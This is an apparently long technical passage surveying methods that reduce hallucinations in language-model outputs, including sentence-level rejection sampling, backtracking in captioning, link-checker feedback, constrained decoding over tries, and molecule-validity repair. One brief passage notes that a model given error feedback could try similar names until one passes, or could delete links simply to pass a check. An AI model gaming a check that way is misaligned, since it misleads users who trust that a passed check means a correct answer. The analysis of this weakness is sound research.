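For longer text, a filter can check each sentence before the model writes the next. Li, Channing and colleagues (2026) describe a version called SHARS in *Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling*. They argue that early hallucinations in a long answer lead to more as the model builds on them, so removing one immediately should prevent some of the later ones.

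According to Papernotes' summary, *Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling* presents a method called SHARS, which splits each new sentence into separate facts and has the model write questions about each one. The model answers each question several times, and if the answers differ too much in meaning, SHARS treats the fact as hallucinated. It discards a sentence if all its facts fail. If only some fail, the model rewrites the sentence from the facts that passed.

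When SHARS rejects a sentence, it keeps that sentence in the context while the model writes the next one, then removes it. This makes the model less likely to repeat the same fact. In a comparison, precision (the share of stated facts that are supported) was 69.4% with this method and 64.8% with a raised temperature. However, the accepted text no longer follows P(w)/Z, because the model generates it with the rejected sentence in context.

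The main test used Qwen3-32B on FactScore, a benchmark that counts supported and unsupported facts in long answers.

| Method | Questions answered | Supported facts | Unsupported facts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 99.5% | 9.7 | 8.8 | 52.4% |
| SHARS, tuned for information | 92.9% | 11.7 | 4.2 | 73.5% |
| SHARS, tuned for precision | 82.4% | 11.1 | 3.1 | 78.4% |

Some of the gain could come from declining hard questions, but most of it must come from the answers SHARS still gives. If the first SHARS setting had merely dropped answers of average length in which every fact was wrong, precision would have risen only to about 56%. The same calculation gives about 63% for the stricter setting.

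Without rewriting, SHARS had to discard every sentence that contained even one bad fact. It answered only 54.4% of the questions, compared with 91.8% with rewriting, and took 60% longer. As in the example with 20 references, the more facts a unit contains, the less likely it is to pass.

SHARS uses roughly 10 to 50 times as much computation as greedy decoding, presumably much of it to ask and answer the questions. Li and colleagues designed the method to work with any detector, so a developer could substitute a lookup for types of reference that have a registry. A lookup would need less computation and would catch invented names that a model repeats consistently, which a test based on disagreement would miss.

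### Backtracking in image descriptions

No registry lists the objects in a picture, so a captioning system needs another way to decide what to reject. In *Generate, but Verify*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models to judge their own phrases. Their method, REVERSE, uses 1.3 million training samples in which each phrase ends with one of two markers, depending on whether it matches the picture.

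When the model finishes a phrase in a caption, REVERSE checks whether the probability of the second marker is above 0.003. If it is, the system goes back to the last phrase that passed and tries again. The threshold is so low because the model rarely gives the marker much probability, even after a hallucinated phrase. Each retry raises the temperature by 0.1, up to 0.5 above the starting value, and adds a hint to the prompt listing the rejected phrases. After ten failed tries in the same place, the system goes back to the end of the previous sentence, in case the problem started earlier.

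Unlike CARS, REVERSE does not ban the tokens it has rejected. Wu and colleagues found that banning rejected tokens often blocked harmless words such as "a" and "the" and made the captions less fluent.

They tested each part of the method on LLaVA-v1.5, a model with 7 billion parameters. The last column shows how many of the picture's objects the caption mentions.

| Version | Mentioned objects that are invented | Captions with an invented object | Real objects mentioned |
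|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.8% | 36.4% | 51.0% |
| With the new training | 7.2% | 36.3% | 53.2% |
| Plus resampling | 6.0% | 30.5% | 51.0% |
| Plus the hint | 6.0% | 30.4% | 52.2% |
| Same, threshold of 0.0003 | 4.0% | 10.2% | 26.9% |

Resampling accounted for most of the modest improvement, but it lowered coverage by about two points, and the hint recovered about half of that loss. Even with up to 50 tries per caption, 30% of captions still contained an invented object, probably because the model's own marker missed most of these objects.

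The stricter threshold's large improvement in the third column is partly due to captions that mention about half as many real objects. The rate per object fell by only a third. On HaloQuest, a set of tricky questions about pictures, the same threshold raised accuracy from 10.7% to 58.8% when the picture did not contain enough information to answer. It lowered accuracy from 39.5% to 18.7% on questions that were answerable but visually difficult.

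Wu and colleagues describe the extra computation as minimal, but they do not report how many extra tokens the system generates. It started backtracking in 63% of 1,004 captions, so backtracking is common. The system can reuse its stored calculations for the text before the rejected phrase, so each retry takes less computation than a new caption.

### Telling the model what failed

The hint in REVERSE is a simple form of feedback. Coding agents often go further and give the model its failed attempt and an error message, such as "no package named google-protobuf". This changes the prompt, so the next output comes from a different distribution and the formulas P(w)/Z and 1/Z no longer apply.

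Including the error message in the retry is useful when a model keeps inventing the same name, since a plain redraw from the same prompt would probably fail again. But the message improves the odds of passing the check without necessarily improving the answer. A model could respond to "no such package" by trying similar names until one happens to be registered. Each retry also takes more compute than a fresh draw, because the model has to process its earlier attempts as well as the prompt.

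Rao and colleagues measured how well feedback works for links. They gave three models a link checker and 435 questions, and let the models correct their answers over several rounds.

| Model | Failed links before | Failed links after | Links the checker could not classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | about 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

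These are large improvements, but the reported failure rates after correction are probably too low. When the researchers opened 600 of the unclassified links in a real browser, 89% led to a page that was live or blocked only to automated visitors. If the other 11% were dead, they would add about two percentage points to the failure rates of GPT-5.1 and Claude. The paper also reports that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links were still hallucinated after correction. That is hard to reconcile with a failure rate of 0.6%, because every hallucinated link counts as failed by definition.

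Some of the improvement may come from citing fewer links. GPT-5.1 averaged 46.4 links per question in the larger test without the checker and 11.1 in the test with it. Claude averaged 28.3 and 18.4. Deleting a bad link is an easy way to pass the check, but the two tests also differed in other ways, so the checker may not have caused the drop.

How well feedback works also depends on the model's ability to use it. The small model gpt-5-nano kept generating links the checker had already flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers still failed.

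Claims are harder to correct than links, according to *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). A checker flagged 3,014 of 7,926 claims in answers based on retrieved documents, and a model then tried to rewrite each one. It proposed 1,686 rewrites, of which 913 passed a final check, or about one for every 3.3 claims it tried to rewrite. Almost half of the proposed rewrites failed that check, so a system that accepted rewrites without checking them would let many errors back in.

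### When every try fails

Any of these methods can run forever on a prompt that has no valid output, so each needs a stopping rule. The figures from the repeat test suggest a low limit. Of the 50 rejected prompts in that example, about 28 would pass within three redraws. Giving the other 22 seven more redraws each would take about 150 draws and perhaps yield one more pass. The models in that test are old, so developers should work out the limit from their own logs. They can record how often the first, second and third redraws succeed, and stop when another try no longer justifies the extra computation.

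What a system does when it runs out of retries matters more than how many it allows. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) describes a system that scores each step of a model's reasoning and resamples the weak ones. If every try at a step fails, the system keeps the highest-scoring candidate. It also limits the total number of rejections, and after reaching that limit, it accepts the first try at every later step.

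Accepting the best-scoring sample once the sampling budget runs out is reasonable for reasoning steps, where a mediocre step may still lead to the right answer. It would be a bad rule for references, because the best-scoring of ten nonexistent packages still doesn't exist. The filter would also stop rejecting on the prompts that produce the most invented names.

SHARS stops after a set number of consecutive rejected sentences and returns the sentences it has accepted so far, or a refusal if there are none. After 50 failed tries, REVERSE returns the caption with a notice that it detected a hallucination and could not correct it. A notice is enough for a person reading a caption, but when an agent is about to run an install command, the next program may ignore the notice, so the system should return an error and no command.

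Repeated failure can also mean that the request is faulty. Wu and colleagues found that REVERSE often returned an empty answer when a question about a picture rested on a false premise. They then ran the model again, prompting it to point out the false premise or the missing information instead of answering. A package filter could do the same. When a user asks for a package that does not exist, every draft that includes it will fail, and the most helpful reply is that the registry has no package by that name.

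## Preventing or repairing invalid outputs instead of discarding them

A system with a full list of permitted names can prevent the model from writing any other name, or it can let the model write freely and then convert invalid outputs into valid ones. Both approaches reduce the number of outputs the model has to generate, because invalid ones aren't discarded. But some outputs are then valid only because the software forced them to be, and these are often wrong.

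### A tree of permitted names

Constrained decoding usually stores the permitted names in a *prefix tree*, also called a trie. Each branch is a token, and names that begin with the same tokens share branches. The software repeats four steps:

1. It finds the tokens that branch off from the current position in the tree. If the text so far is already a complete name, the model may also stop there.
2. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, a step known as *masking*.
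3. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. It draws a token and moves along that branch.

Suppose the tree contains only three real packages, `protobuf`, `google-auth` and `google-genai`. After "google-", the model in the earlier example gives "proto" a probability of 90%, but the tree has no such branch, so the software has to draw "auth" or "genai". The user then gets a real package that does a different job.

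In an early large example, *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval*, De Cao, Izacard and colleagues (2020) trained a model to link names in a text to Wikipedia articles by writing the articles' titles. Given "In 1503, Leonardo began painting the Mona Lisa", the model copies the sentence, puts brackets around "Leonardo" and adds the title "Leonardo da Vinci". The tree of titles restricts the model's output only while it is writing a title, just as *PackMonitor* applies its list of package names only within install commands.

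The tree for about 6 million titles took up 600 megabytes. On six test sets where the model had to identify a marked name, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) averaged 79.6 out of 100 without constraints. The score rose to 85.1 with the full tree, and to 88.8 when the tree for each name contained only a short list of candidates. Much of the improvement therefore came from avoiding invalid titles, and the rest from having fewer titles to choose from.

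### Lists that change

Shops and video sites now use the same method for recommendations. The model generates a *Semantic ID*, a short sequence of tokens that identifies one item, and similar items have IDs that start with the same tokens. The model can generate an ID that matches no item, just as it can generate the name of a package that doesn't exist. It can also generate the ID of a real item that is out of stock.

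Su, Katsman and colleagues (2026), in *Vectorizing the Trie*, describe a YouTube system that can recommend only videos from the past seven days, about 20 million of them. They argue against filtering afterwards because the model might use all its available computation on invalid items, leaving nothing to recommend. Every video the system recommended met the seven-day restriction.

Speed used to be a serious obstacle. Following an ordinary tree on the main processor added 31.3 milliseconds per token, more than twice the time the model itself needed. Su and colleagues cut the delay to 0.033 milliseconds by storing the tree as flat arrays that an AI chip can read in one go. Some other shortcuts are inexact. One stored the permitted beginnings in compressed form and wrongly accepted 2.1% of invalid ones, so a system that uses it must still check at the end that each output exists.

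A tree can also help a model suggest items that did not exist when it was trained. Su and colleagues removed the newest 2% of products from the training data for three Amazon categories, then tested the model on customers whose next product was one of these. Without a constraint, its top suggestion was never right. When a tree limited it to the new products, its top suggestion was right 1.2% to 4.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% to 0.4% for random guesses from the same list. Limiting the choices to new products makes the task easier, because the answer is always one of them. The benefit may also be smaller for packages, because a package's name often carries less information about its purpose than a Semantic ID does about a product.

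The list of permitted entries may change with each request. *LEGIT* (Fang, Liu and Saliba, 2026) describes a search engine for Uber Eats that writes a whole page of restaurants and dishes. Each restaurant must deliver to the user's address, each dish must belong to the restaurant above it, and nothing may appear twice. The entries are numbered so that those under each branch of a tree have consecutive numbers. The software can then check whether a branch still contains a permitted entry by looking up its range of numbers, without building a new tree for each user.

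Package indexes change more slowly, but an old tree still causes errors. *PackMonitor*'s list of PyPI names is about 150,000 shorter than the current index, and a model limited to that list could not recommend any of the missing packages.

### How masking changes the probabilities

Masking checks whether a valid name is still possible but ignores the probability the model assigns to it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that every name has two tokens and the model starts with A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. The next token completes a valid name 1% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B.

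| | Rejection sampling | Masking |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted outputs that start with A | 9% | 90% |
| Accepted outputs that start with B | 91% | 10% |
| Average number of draws | 10.1 | 1 |

Without a filter, 0.9% of outputs are valid names that start with A (0.90 × 0.01) and 9% are valid names that start with B (0.10 × 0.90). Rejection sampling preserves this one-to-ten ratio. Masking allows both first letters, so 90% of outputs still start with A, and the software then forces the model to finish one of the few valid names that start with A. Masking takes about a tenth of the computation here, but it mostly returns names that the model would almost never have written otherwise.

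In general, let mₜ be the total probability that the model gives to the permitted tokens at step t. Rejection sampling turns the probability P(w) of a valid output into P(w)/Z, where Z is the acceptance rate. Masking turns it into

P(w) / (m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ)

The divisor varies between outputs. In the example, it is 0.01 for names that start with A and 0.9 for names that start with B, so masking makes the A names 100 times as probable as before, but the B names only about 1.1 times as probable.

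How much the two methods' results can differ depends on the acceptance rate, the share of outputs that are valid. Neither method makes any valid output less probable, so they can differ only in how they redistribute the probability of the invalid outputs. If 95% of outputs for a prompt are valid, switching methods changes at most 5% of the results. The results can differ most on prompts for which the model nearly always invents a name, and rejection sampling also takes longest on these prompts.

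*Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (Ye, Jain and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a shopper who wants soccer shoes. The shop has "used soccer shoes" and "soccer gloves" but no item called "soccer shoes". The model starts with "soccer" 60% of the time and would then usually continue with "shoes", but masking leaves "gloves" as the only option. The shopper gets gloves 60% of the time, compared with about 15% under rejection sampling.

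They also prove that for any acceptance rate Z, some model and list produce a distortion that grows with ln(1/Z). They conclude that the bias is universal, but the theorem only shows that such cases exist. If every permitted opening led to a valid name equally often, masking would not distort the choice between openings.

### Correcting the distortion

The product m₁ × … × mₙ takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already calculated the probabilities. A very low value means the software overrode the model, which is a useful warning. For example, if a user asks for a package that does not exist, masking will return some other package without an error, but the product will often be low.

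Ye and colleagues' method, DISC, uses this number to correct the distortion. It draws a name with masking and accepts it with a probability equal to the product. In the example, it would accept 1% of the names that start with A and 90% of those that start with B, which restores the right ratio. With no limit on tries, this takes 10.1 draws on average, the same number as rejection sampling.

DISC can stop early and still return a valid name. After K rejections, it draws K more names and picks one at random, weighted by their products. With K = 4, the example would take about six draws on average and never more than eight. Names starting with A would make up 47% of the results, which is much better than 90% but still far from the correct 9%.

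Ye and colleagues tested DISC on tasks where the model had to write the title of the right Wikipedia page. The scores below are out of 100, and the first two rows are averages over several datasets.

| Task | No constraint | Masking | DISC, K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying a name in a text | 76.4 | 76.8 | 80.0 |
| Finding a relevant page | 58.8 | 61.6 | 64.0 |
| Finding a page, with a model not trained for the task | 34.0 | 60.0 | 73.5 |

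In the first row, masking alone made every title valid but hardly increased how many were correct. The last row is less certain, because Ye and colleagues expected DISC with K = 1 to perform the same as masking, but it scored 64.0. A difference of a few points on that task may therefore be noise.

If the list of permitted names is short, a system can avoid both the distortion and the repeated draws. The model computes the probability of each complete name, and the system draws one according to those probabilities. This is practical for an agent with 30 tools, but not for all of PyPI.

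### Why no efficient model can do this exactly

To pass the check every time and keep the right probabilities, a model that writes one token at a time would need the rate at which each opening leads to a valid output before it chooses the first token. In the example, it would have to start with A 9% of the time, and calculating that figure requires the 1% and the 90%.

Kim and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general for any efficient model, assuming P ≠ NP, the widely held conjecture that some problems cannot be solved quickly even though their solutions can be checked quickly.

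The proof uses a model that writes a hard puzzle followed by an attempted solution, and a filter that accepts the output only if the solution works, so the accepted outputs contain only solvable puzzles. Suppose an efficient token-by-token model had exactly the same distribution as these accepted outputs. It would give a puzzle a probability above zero only if the puzzle had a solution. Anyone could then check whether a puzzle was solvable by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to the puzzle's tokens, without looking for a solution. For some kinds of puzzle, such a quick test would contradict P ≠ NP.

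The theorem proves that this problem exists only for some combinations of model and filter. A list of package names is far simpler than a puzzle, and in principle a program could add up the probabilities of all the names under each branch. But those probabilities change with every prompt, so the program would have to run the model on hundreds of thousands of names each time. CARS, the adaptive form of rejection sampling, avoids this computation by learning about the bad branches from its failed draws.

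Fine-tuning does not get around the theorem either, so Kim and colleagues still run a filter after their tuned model.

### When the system needs several names

Search and recommendation systems usually need a ranked list, so they use *beam search* instead of random draws. The software keeps a fixed number of the most probable unfinished names at each step and extends all of them at the next.

Beam search can avoid some of the distortion. De Cao and colleagues masked the forbidden tokens without scaling up the others and found that this worked better, and the example suggests why. If A and B each lead to one valid name, the unscaled probabilities are 0.9% for the A name and 9% for the B name, so the B name correctly ranks first. But this works only if the search keeps both openings after the first step, because a search that keeps only one will keep A and never reach the B name.

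Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Constrained Auto-Regressive Decoding Constrains Generative Retrieval* that these problems remain even for a hypothetical model that predicts exactly how relevant every possible document is to a query. They use masking to limit this model to the documents in a particular collection.

Masking causes errors because the model's token probabilities don't account for which documents the collection contains. Suppose all documents are equally relevant, and one opening token leads to ten documents in the collection while another leads to only one. The model assigns both openings the same probability, so the lone document becomes ten times as probable as each of the others. The error tends to shrink as the collection grows, because the number of documents under each opening evens out. It is larger when most of the probability is concentrated on a few documents.

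Beam search causes a separate error because it ranks openings by their total probability. An opening that leads to 40 mediocre documents with a 1% probability each ranks above one that leads to a single excellent document with a 15% probability. For one type of distribution with few relevant documents, Wu, Yang and colleagues prove that the top-ranked opening is very likely to be good, but that the search finds at most about half of the good openings.

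They found a similar pattern in a collection of 8.8 million web passages, using another model's relevance scores as the ground truth. The codes for these passages had 256 possible first tokens. The most probable first token led to one of the 50 most relevant passages for 70% to 91% of queries, depending on the query set. But the 50 most probable first tokens included only 54% to 68% of all the first tokens that led to such a passage.

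The results cover only the first token, and the study did not test how the two errors combine. The masking error also disappears if the model is trained on the same fixed collection it will search. That may be realistic for a company's internal documents, but less so for a package index that grows every day.

Starting from a shortlist is one way to avoid losing good names early. *Speculative Decoding for Semantic-ID-Based Generative Recommendations* (2026) arranges a draft list of candidate items in a small tree, and the model computes their exact probabilities in one pass. A coding assistant could do the same with the results of a package search, though it could then recommend only packages the search had found.

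### Molecules that are always valid

The most direct comparison between discarding invalid outputs and preventing them comes from chemistry. Models can design molecules by writing them in SMILES, a notation in which letters represent atoms and parentheses mark side branches. Acetic acid, for example, is `CC(=O)O`. A string with a missing parenthesis, or with too many bonds on one atom, does not describe any molecule.

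SELFIES is a newer notation in which every string describes a valid molecule, partly because the program that decodes the string adjusts bonds to fit the atom. If the next symbol calls for a double bond but the atom has room for only a single one, the decoder makes a single bond.

In *Invalid SMILES are beneficial rather than detrimental to chemical language models*, Skinnider (2024) trained 90 models on SMILES and 90 on SELFIES. Each training set contained 30,000 to 300,000 molecules, mostly from ChEMBL, a database of molecules with known biological effects. Skinnider drew 500,000 strings from each model, discarded the invalid ones and measured how closely the new molecules resembled the training set as a group. The main measure was the Fréchet ChemNet distance, which compares the chemical and biological properties of two sets of molecules.

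In the main experiment, 90.2% of the SMILES strings were valid, compared with 100% of the SELFIES strings, but the SMILES models matched the training set significantly better. This held for training sets of different sizes and types, and for transformers as well as the older type of network that Skinnider used in most tests. The advantage of SMILES was larger when the SMILES models produced more invalid strings.

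Skinnider's explanation is that the invalid strings were mostly poor samples anyway. In samples of 10 million strings per model, invalid strings with any of the six types of error had lower probabilities than valid ones. This was partly because the invalid strings were longer, and longer strings tend to be less probable, but their average probability per token was also lower. Discarding invalid strings therefore removed many of the models' least probable outputs.

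This alone does not show that discarding was the cause, since the two notations differ in other ways. Skinnider therefore took strings from the SELFIES models and relaxed the decoder's rules, first by letting carbon atoms have five bonds instead of four. Some strings now described impossible molecules, and Skinnider discarded them. The remaining molecules matched the training set better than when the decoder had forced every string to be valid. Removing the limits on bonds entirely improved the match further.

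This is strong evidence because the models and their strings stayed the same, and only the treatment of the invalid strings changed. The SMILES models generally remained ahead, however, so that treatment does not explain the whole gap. The improvement was not statistically significant for models trained on GDB-13, a database of about 975 million small molecules (p = 0.17).

Forced validity also changed the kinds of molecules the models produced. The SELFIES models generated too few aromatic rings, such as the ring in benzene, and too many non-aromatic ones. The strings that needed the decoder's corrections had the same imbalance, and discarding them reduced it.

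The bias also affected how well the models explored new molecules. Skinnider trained models on 100,000 molecules from GDB-13 and drew 100 million strings from each. The SELFIES models produced more valid molecules, but many were outside GDB-13, and the SMILES models found more of the database's molecules.

SMILES also has biases. According to *Exploring the GDB-13 chemical space using deep generative models* (2019), SMILES models have trouble with molecules that contain many rings, partly because the strings for these molecules are longer and more complicated. Discarding invalid strings could make such molecules even rarer in the output.

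A notation can also make mistakes less common without forcing every string to be valid. DeepSMILES, which simplifies the SMILES rules for brackets and rings, raised the share of valid predictions from 43.5% to 54.2% in *Transformer-based molecular fragment prediction using SMILES and DeepSMILES representations*. The valid predictions were about as close to the right answer in both notations, with an average similarity of 0.66 for DeepSMILES and 0.67 for SMILES.

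### How far the chemistry results apply to references

A string is chemically valid if it describes a molecule that obeys the basic rules of bonding, even if nobody has ever made that molecule. The check does not look the molecule up in a registry. The closest equivalent for a package is a name that uses only permitted characters, as `google-protobuf` does.

Skinnider's finding that invalid outputs are improbable may not apply to invented references. In tests by Spracklen and colleagues, many invented package names came back on every rerun, and blocking low-probability tokens made hallucinations slightly more common. Discarding such names removes outputs to which the model assigns high probability, so it is unlikely to improve the remaining outputs the way discarding invalid SMILES strings did.

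The result about forced validity is more likely to carry over, because the SELFIES decoder and a tree of package names both intervene when the model would otherwise write something invalid, and both keep the output. However, the tree forces the choice before the model writes the next token, so the model can at least adapt the rest of its answer to the new name.

The goals also differ, since Skinnider mostly judged whether a large set of molecules had the right mix of properties, while a developer usually needs one particular package. A better test for references is whether forcing an output to be valid also makes it correct.

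### Repairing an invalid output

Tao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Make Large Language Models Generate 100% Valid Molecules?*, ran such a test by giving language models written descriptions of molecules and checking whether they wrote exactly the molecule described. GPT-4 saw ten examples before each task. The results for MolT5, a smaller model trained on molecules, come from earlier work.

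| Method | Valid | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing SMILES | 89.9% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4 writing SELFIES | 100% | 17.9% |
| GPT-4 writing SMILES, with repairs by GPT-3.5 | 98.1% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4 writing SMILES, with repairs by fixed rules | 100% | 28.2% |
| MolT5 | 95.8% | 31.8% |
| MolT5 with constrained decoding | 99.6% | 31.4% |

None of the methods that raised validity made the answers much more accurate. SELFIES did the most harm, partly because it is newer and GPT-4 had probably seen much less of it in training. The models are old, and newer ones may write valid strings more often.

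SmiSelf, the rule-based repair, ignores errors such as an extra bracket, then converts the result to SELFIES and back. It made all the invalid strings valid, but the share of right answers rose by only 0.2 percentage points. Since 10.1% of the strings had been invalid, only about 2% of the repaired ones were the right molecule, compared with about 31% of those valid from the start. Users have good reason to trust a repaired string much less than the others, but without a warning they wouldn't know it had been repaired.

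Repair works better when many answers are acceptable. Tao and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 a few molecules from a class and asked for new ones. For acrylates, which are used to make plastics, only 23% of its strings were valid and 19% were valid acrylates. After the repair, all were valid and 83% were acrylates. The model had correctly written the features that define the class, and the errors were elsewhere in the string.

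A model can also learn to repair invalid strings. Schoenmaker, Béquignon and colleagues (2023), in *UnCorrupt SMILES*, added errors to valid strings and trained a model to undo them. On new strings with one added error, it produced a valid molecule 93% of the time but recovered the original only 78% of the time, so about one in six of its valid repairs was a different molecule.

The repair model did worse on real errors from four molecule generators, making only 35% to 80% of their invalid strings valid. Training it on strings with 12 errors each raised this to between 62% and 95%. But this also trained it to make more changes, which led it away from the original molecule more often. On strings with one error, the new version recovered the original only 70.5% of the time.

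The first version also altered 14% of strings that were already valid. A system should therefore run the existence check first and repair only the outputs that fail.

The best references to repair are those with enough correct detail to identify the intended paper. In Niimi's test of 100 citations, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong. A program could fix these by copying the full record from a bibliographic database. The 17 citations that matched nothing have no record to copy, and replacing each with the closest title would only substitute a different, real paper for the invented one.

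Package names provide much less information for making a repair. More than half of the 104 names that all five of Churilov's models invented are one character away from the name of a registered package. A program could easily substitute the registered name, but that package may not do what the user needs. It is safer to suggest the registered name, along with the package's description, and have the model or the user confirm it before installation.

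## What wrong verdicts by the filter cost

Even a perfect existence check makes *false acceptances* (wrong outputs it lets through), because it approves every real package, including those that do the wrong job. A check with an incomplete registry also makes *false rejections* (correct outputs it discards).

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives a formula for how often a system with such a filter submits a correct answer. The system draws up to N outputs for a prompt and submits the first one that passes. Let s be the probability that the filter accepts a single output, and a the probability that the output is both correct and accepted.

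1. The first output is right and passes with probability a.
2. The system needs a second output only if the filter rejects the first, which has probability 1 − s. The second output therefore adds (1 − s)a to the chance of success.
3. The third adds (1 − s)²a, and so on up to the Nth.

The sum is

S = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor, a/s, is the share of accepted outputs that are right, and it does not depend on N. The second factor is the probability that at least one of the N outputs passes. It approaches 1 as N grows, so a/s is the upper limit on the success rate.

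Suppose 80% of a model's references are correct, 15% exist but are wrong, and 5% do not exist. A perfect existence check accepts the first two groups, which make up 95% of references. If the model generates a new reference after each rejection, it gives a correct one 80% of the time with one attempt, 84.0% with up to two, and 84.2% with up to three. More attempts would not noticeably raise this figure, because the ceiling is 0.80/0.95. The other 15.8% of answers contain a real but wrong reference, slightly more than the 15% without a filter. A second check that caught half of these wrong references and rejected no correct ones would raise the ceiling to 91.4%.

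The 84.2% figure is calculated as if every prompt had the same mix of outcomes. If each prompt always produced the same reference, redrawing would never help and accuracy would stay at 80%. Whatever the mix, the gain is at most five percentage points, because the filter replaces only 5% of the references.

### Why later tries are worse

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) make the argument about the ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks with unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and check the results. The original tests served as the filter, and extended versions with many more tests determined which solutions were correct. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution turned decimals into whole numbers but passed the original tests because they contained only whole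 numbers.

The weaker the model, the larger the share of wrong solutions among those that passed the filter. For several weak models, the solutions that passed were right less often than a single unfiltered answer from GPT-4o, so those models could not match GPT-4o with any number of samples.

Stroebl and colleagues also looked for the best number of tries when a wrong answer has a cost. Their simple model of the process divides tasks into easy and hard. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58% of tasks were easy, with an 87% chance of a right solution per try, and 42% were hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accepted every right solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. Those values give the following probabilities for each try, assuming the filter rejected all the earlier ones:

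| Try | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Share of accepted solutions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 56% | 11% | 16% |
| Second | 26% | 19% | 42% |
| Third | 15% | 21% | 58% |

The model's ability does not change between tries. But most easy tasks pass on the first try, so a task that has been rejected once has an 83% chance of being hard. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the system should stop after two tries, because the third is more likely to do harm than good. If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm, the system should not try at all.

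The experiments with real samples gave similar results. When the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison. At lower penalties, the best number was much higher for the Code Llama and Command models than for the others, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why. The models are old, and the human-written tests never rejected a correct answer, so the exact numbers probably do not apply to today's systems.

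The same pattern plausibly holds for package names. If a prompt has already produced three invented names, the model probably does not know the right package, so a fourth name that passes the filter deserves less trust than one that passed on the first try. A system could count the rejections and warn the user when there are many.

### Errors that models and judges share

Iyengar tested the formula on public data from 26 models and seven benchmarks in math, science and programming. The gap between producing a right answer and selecting it was sometimes very large. With enough samples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer to 98% of the problems in a math test, but its most common answer was right only about 43% of the time.

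Iyengar found that stronger models had a higher false acceptance rate, meaning that a larger share of their wrong solutions passed the tests. The original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. This result can differ from that of Stroebl and colleagues without contradicting it, because they measured the share of passing solutions that were wrong.

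Suppose GPT-4o is right 90% of the time and Vicuna 10% (these two numbers are made up). Of every 1,000 solutions, GPT-4o writes 100 wrong ones, of which 31 pass the tests, and Vicuna writes 900 wrong ones, of which about 14 pass. Only 3% of GPT-4o's passing solutions are wrong, compared with 12% of Vicuna's. A stronger model makes fewer errors, but the tests miss a larger share of them. Iyengar reused the earlier study's samples for HumanEval and MBPP, so only the similar result on a third benchmark, CodeContests, is new evidence.

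The formula treats draws for the same prompt as independent, but prompts differ greatly in difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved math problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would produce a right answer to 96% of them. The real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Adding a second model helped less than expected because the models failed on many of the same problems. A calculation that assumed independent failures predicted that adding Gemma-7B would raise the share of problems with a right answer by five percentage points, but the share rose by 1.6.

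Judges also share errors. Iyengar used data in which eight language models judged answers to MATH-500, a set of math problems. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight models. When most judges make the same mistake, a majority vote makes it more consistently than a single judge does.

In Iyengar's example, 40% of answers are right, and every judge accepts the same 90% of these and rejects the other 10%. Of the wrong answers, 60% are convincing, and each judge has a 75% chance of accepting any one of them. The chance is 5% for the other wrong answers. A single judge accepts 47% of wrong answers on average, but the majority of a very large panel accepts 60%, because it accepts every convincing one. The ceiling, which is the share of accepted answers that are right, therefore falls from 56% to 50%.

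More judges lower the ceiling if they increase the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. The real judges barely met this condition on MATH-500. Going from one vote to the majority of nine multiplied the acceptance of wrong answers by 1.052 and of right answers by 1.026, and it changed the success rate by at most 0.3 points. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, nine votes reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the success rate by up to 4.8 points. The effect of extra judges therefore has to be measured for each task.

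A second registry is even less useful than a second judge for catching references that exist but are wrong. If the package `avro` is wrong for the task, every accurate registry will still list it.

### Real references that the registry lacks

Stroebl and colleagues consider false rejections less serious than false acceptances because the system can generate another answer. This works if the filter rejects right answers at random. But a lookup always rejects a real reference that is missing from its database, so the output can pass only if the model names a different one.

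A check against PyPI will never accept a company's internal package, because the package is not on PyPI. If that package is the right answer, a is zero and the success rate is zero for any number of draws. But s is not zero, because the model will eventually name a public package that passes, so the false rejection leads to a false acceptance.

The number of real references a check rejects depends heavily on how it combines its sources. *HALLMARK* compared three rules for combining the same lookups in Crossref, OpenAlex and the preprint server arXiv. Some of the bad citations in this test refer to real papers but get details wrong.

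| Reject a citation if its title is missing from | Real citations rejected | Bad citations caught |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three databases | 72.9% | 83.5% |
| At least two | 20.1% | 41.7% |
| All three | 4.9% | 25.1% |

Each database has gaps, so a paper missing from one is often in another. The strictest rule therefore rejects nearly three quarters of real citations. The most lenient rule catches few bad citations, mainly because many of them have a real paper's title but an error elsewhere, such as the wrong venue.

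When checking millions of references, a filter that rejects any that fail the first lookup can discard mostly real ones. The first lookup in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* failed to match 4.9% of 111 million references. Removing non-academic sources, such as news articles, cut this to 2.33%, and extracting the titles again cut it to 1.54%. By comparison, the estimated rate of hallucinated references in August 2025 was between 0.21% and 1.91%, depending on the collection of papers.

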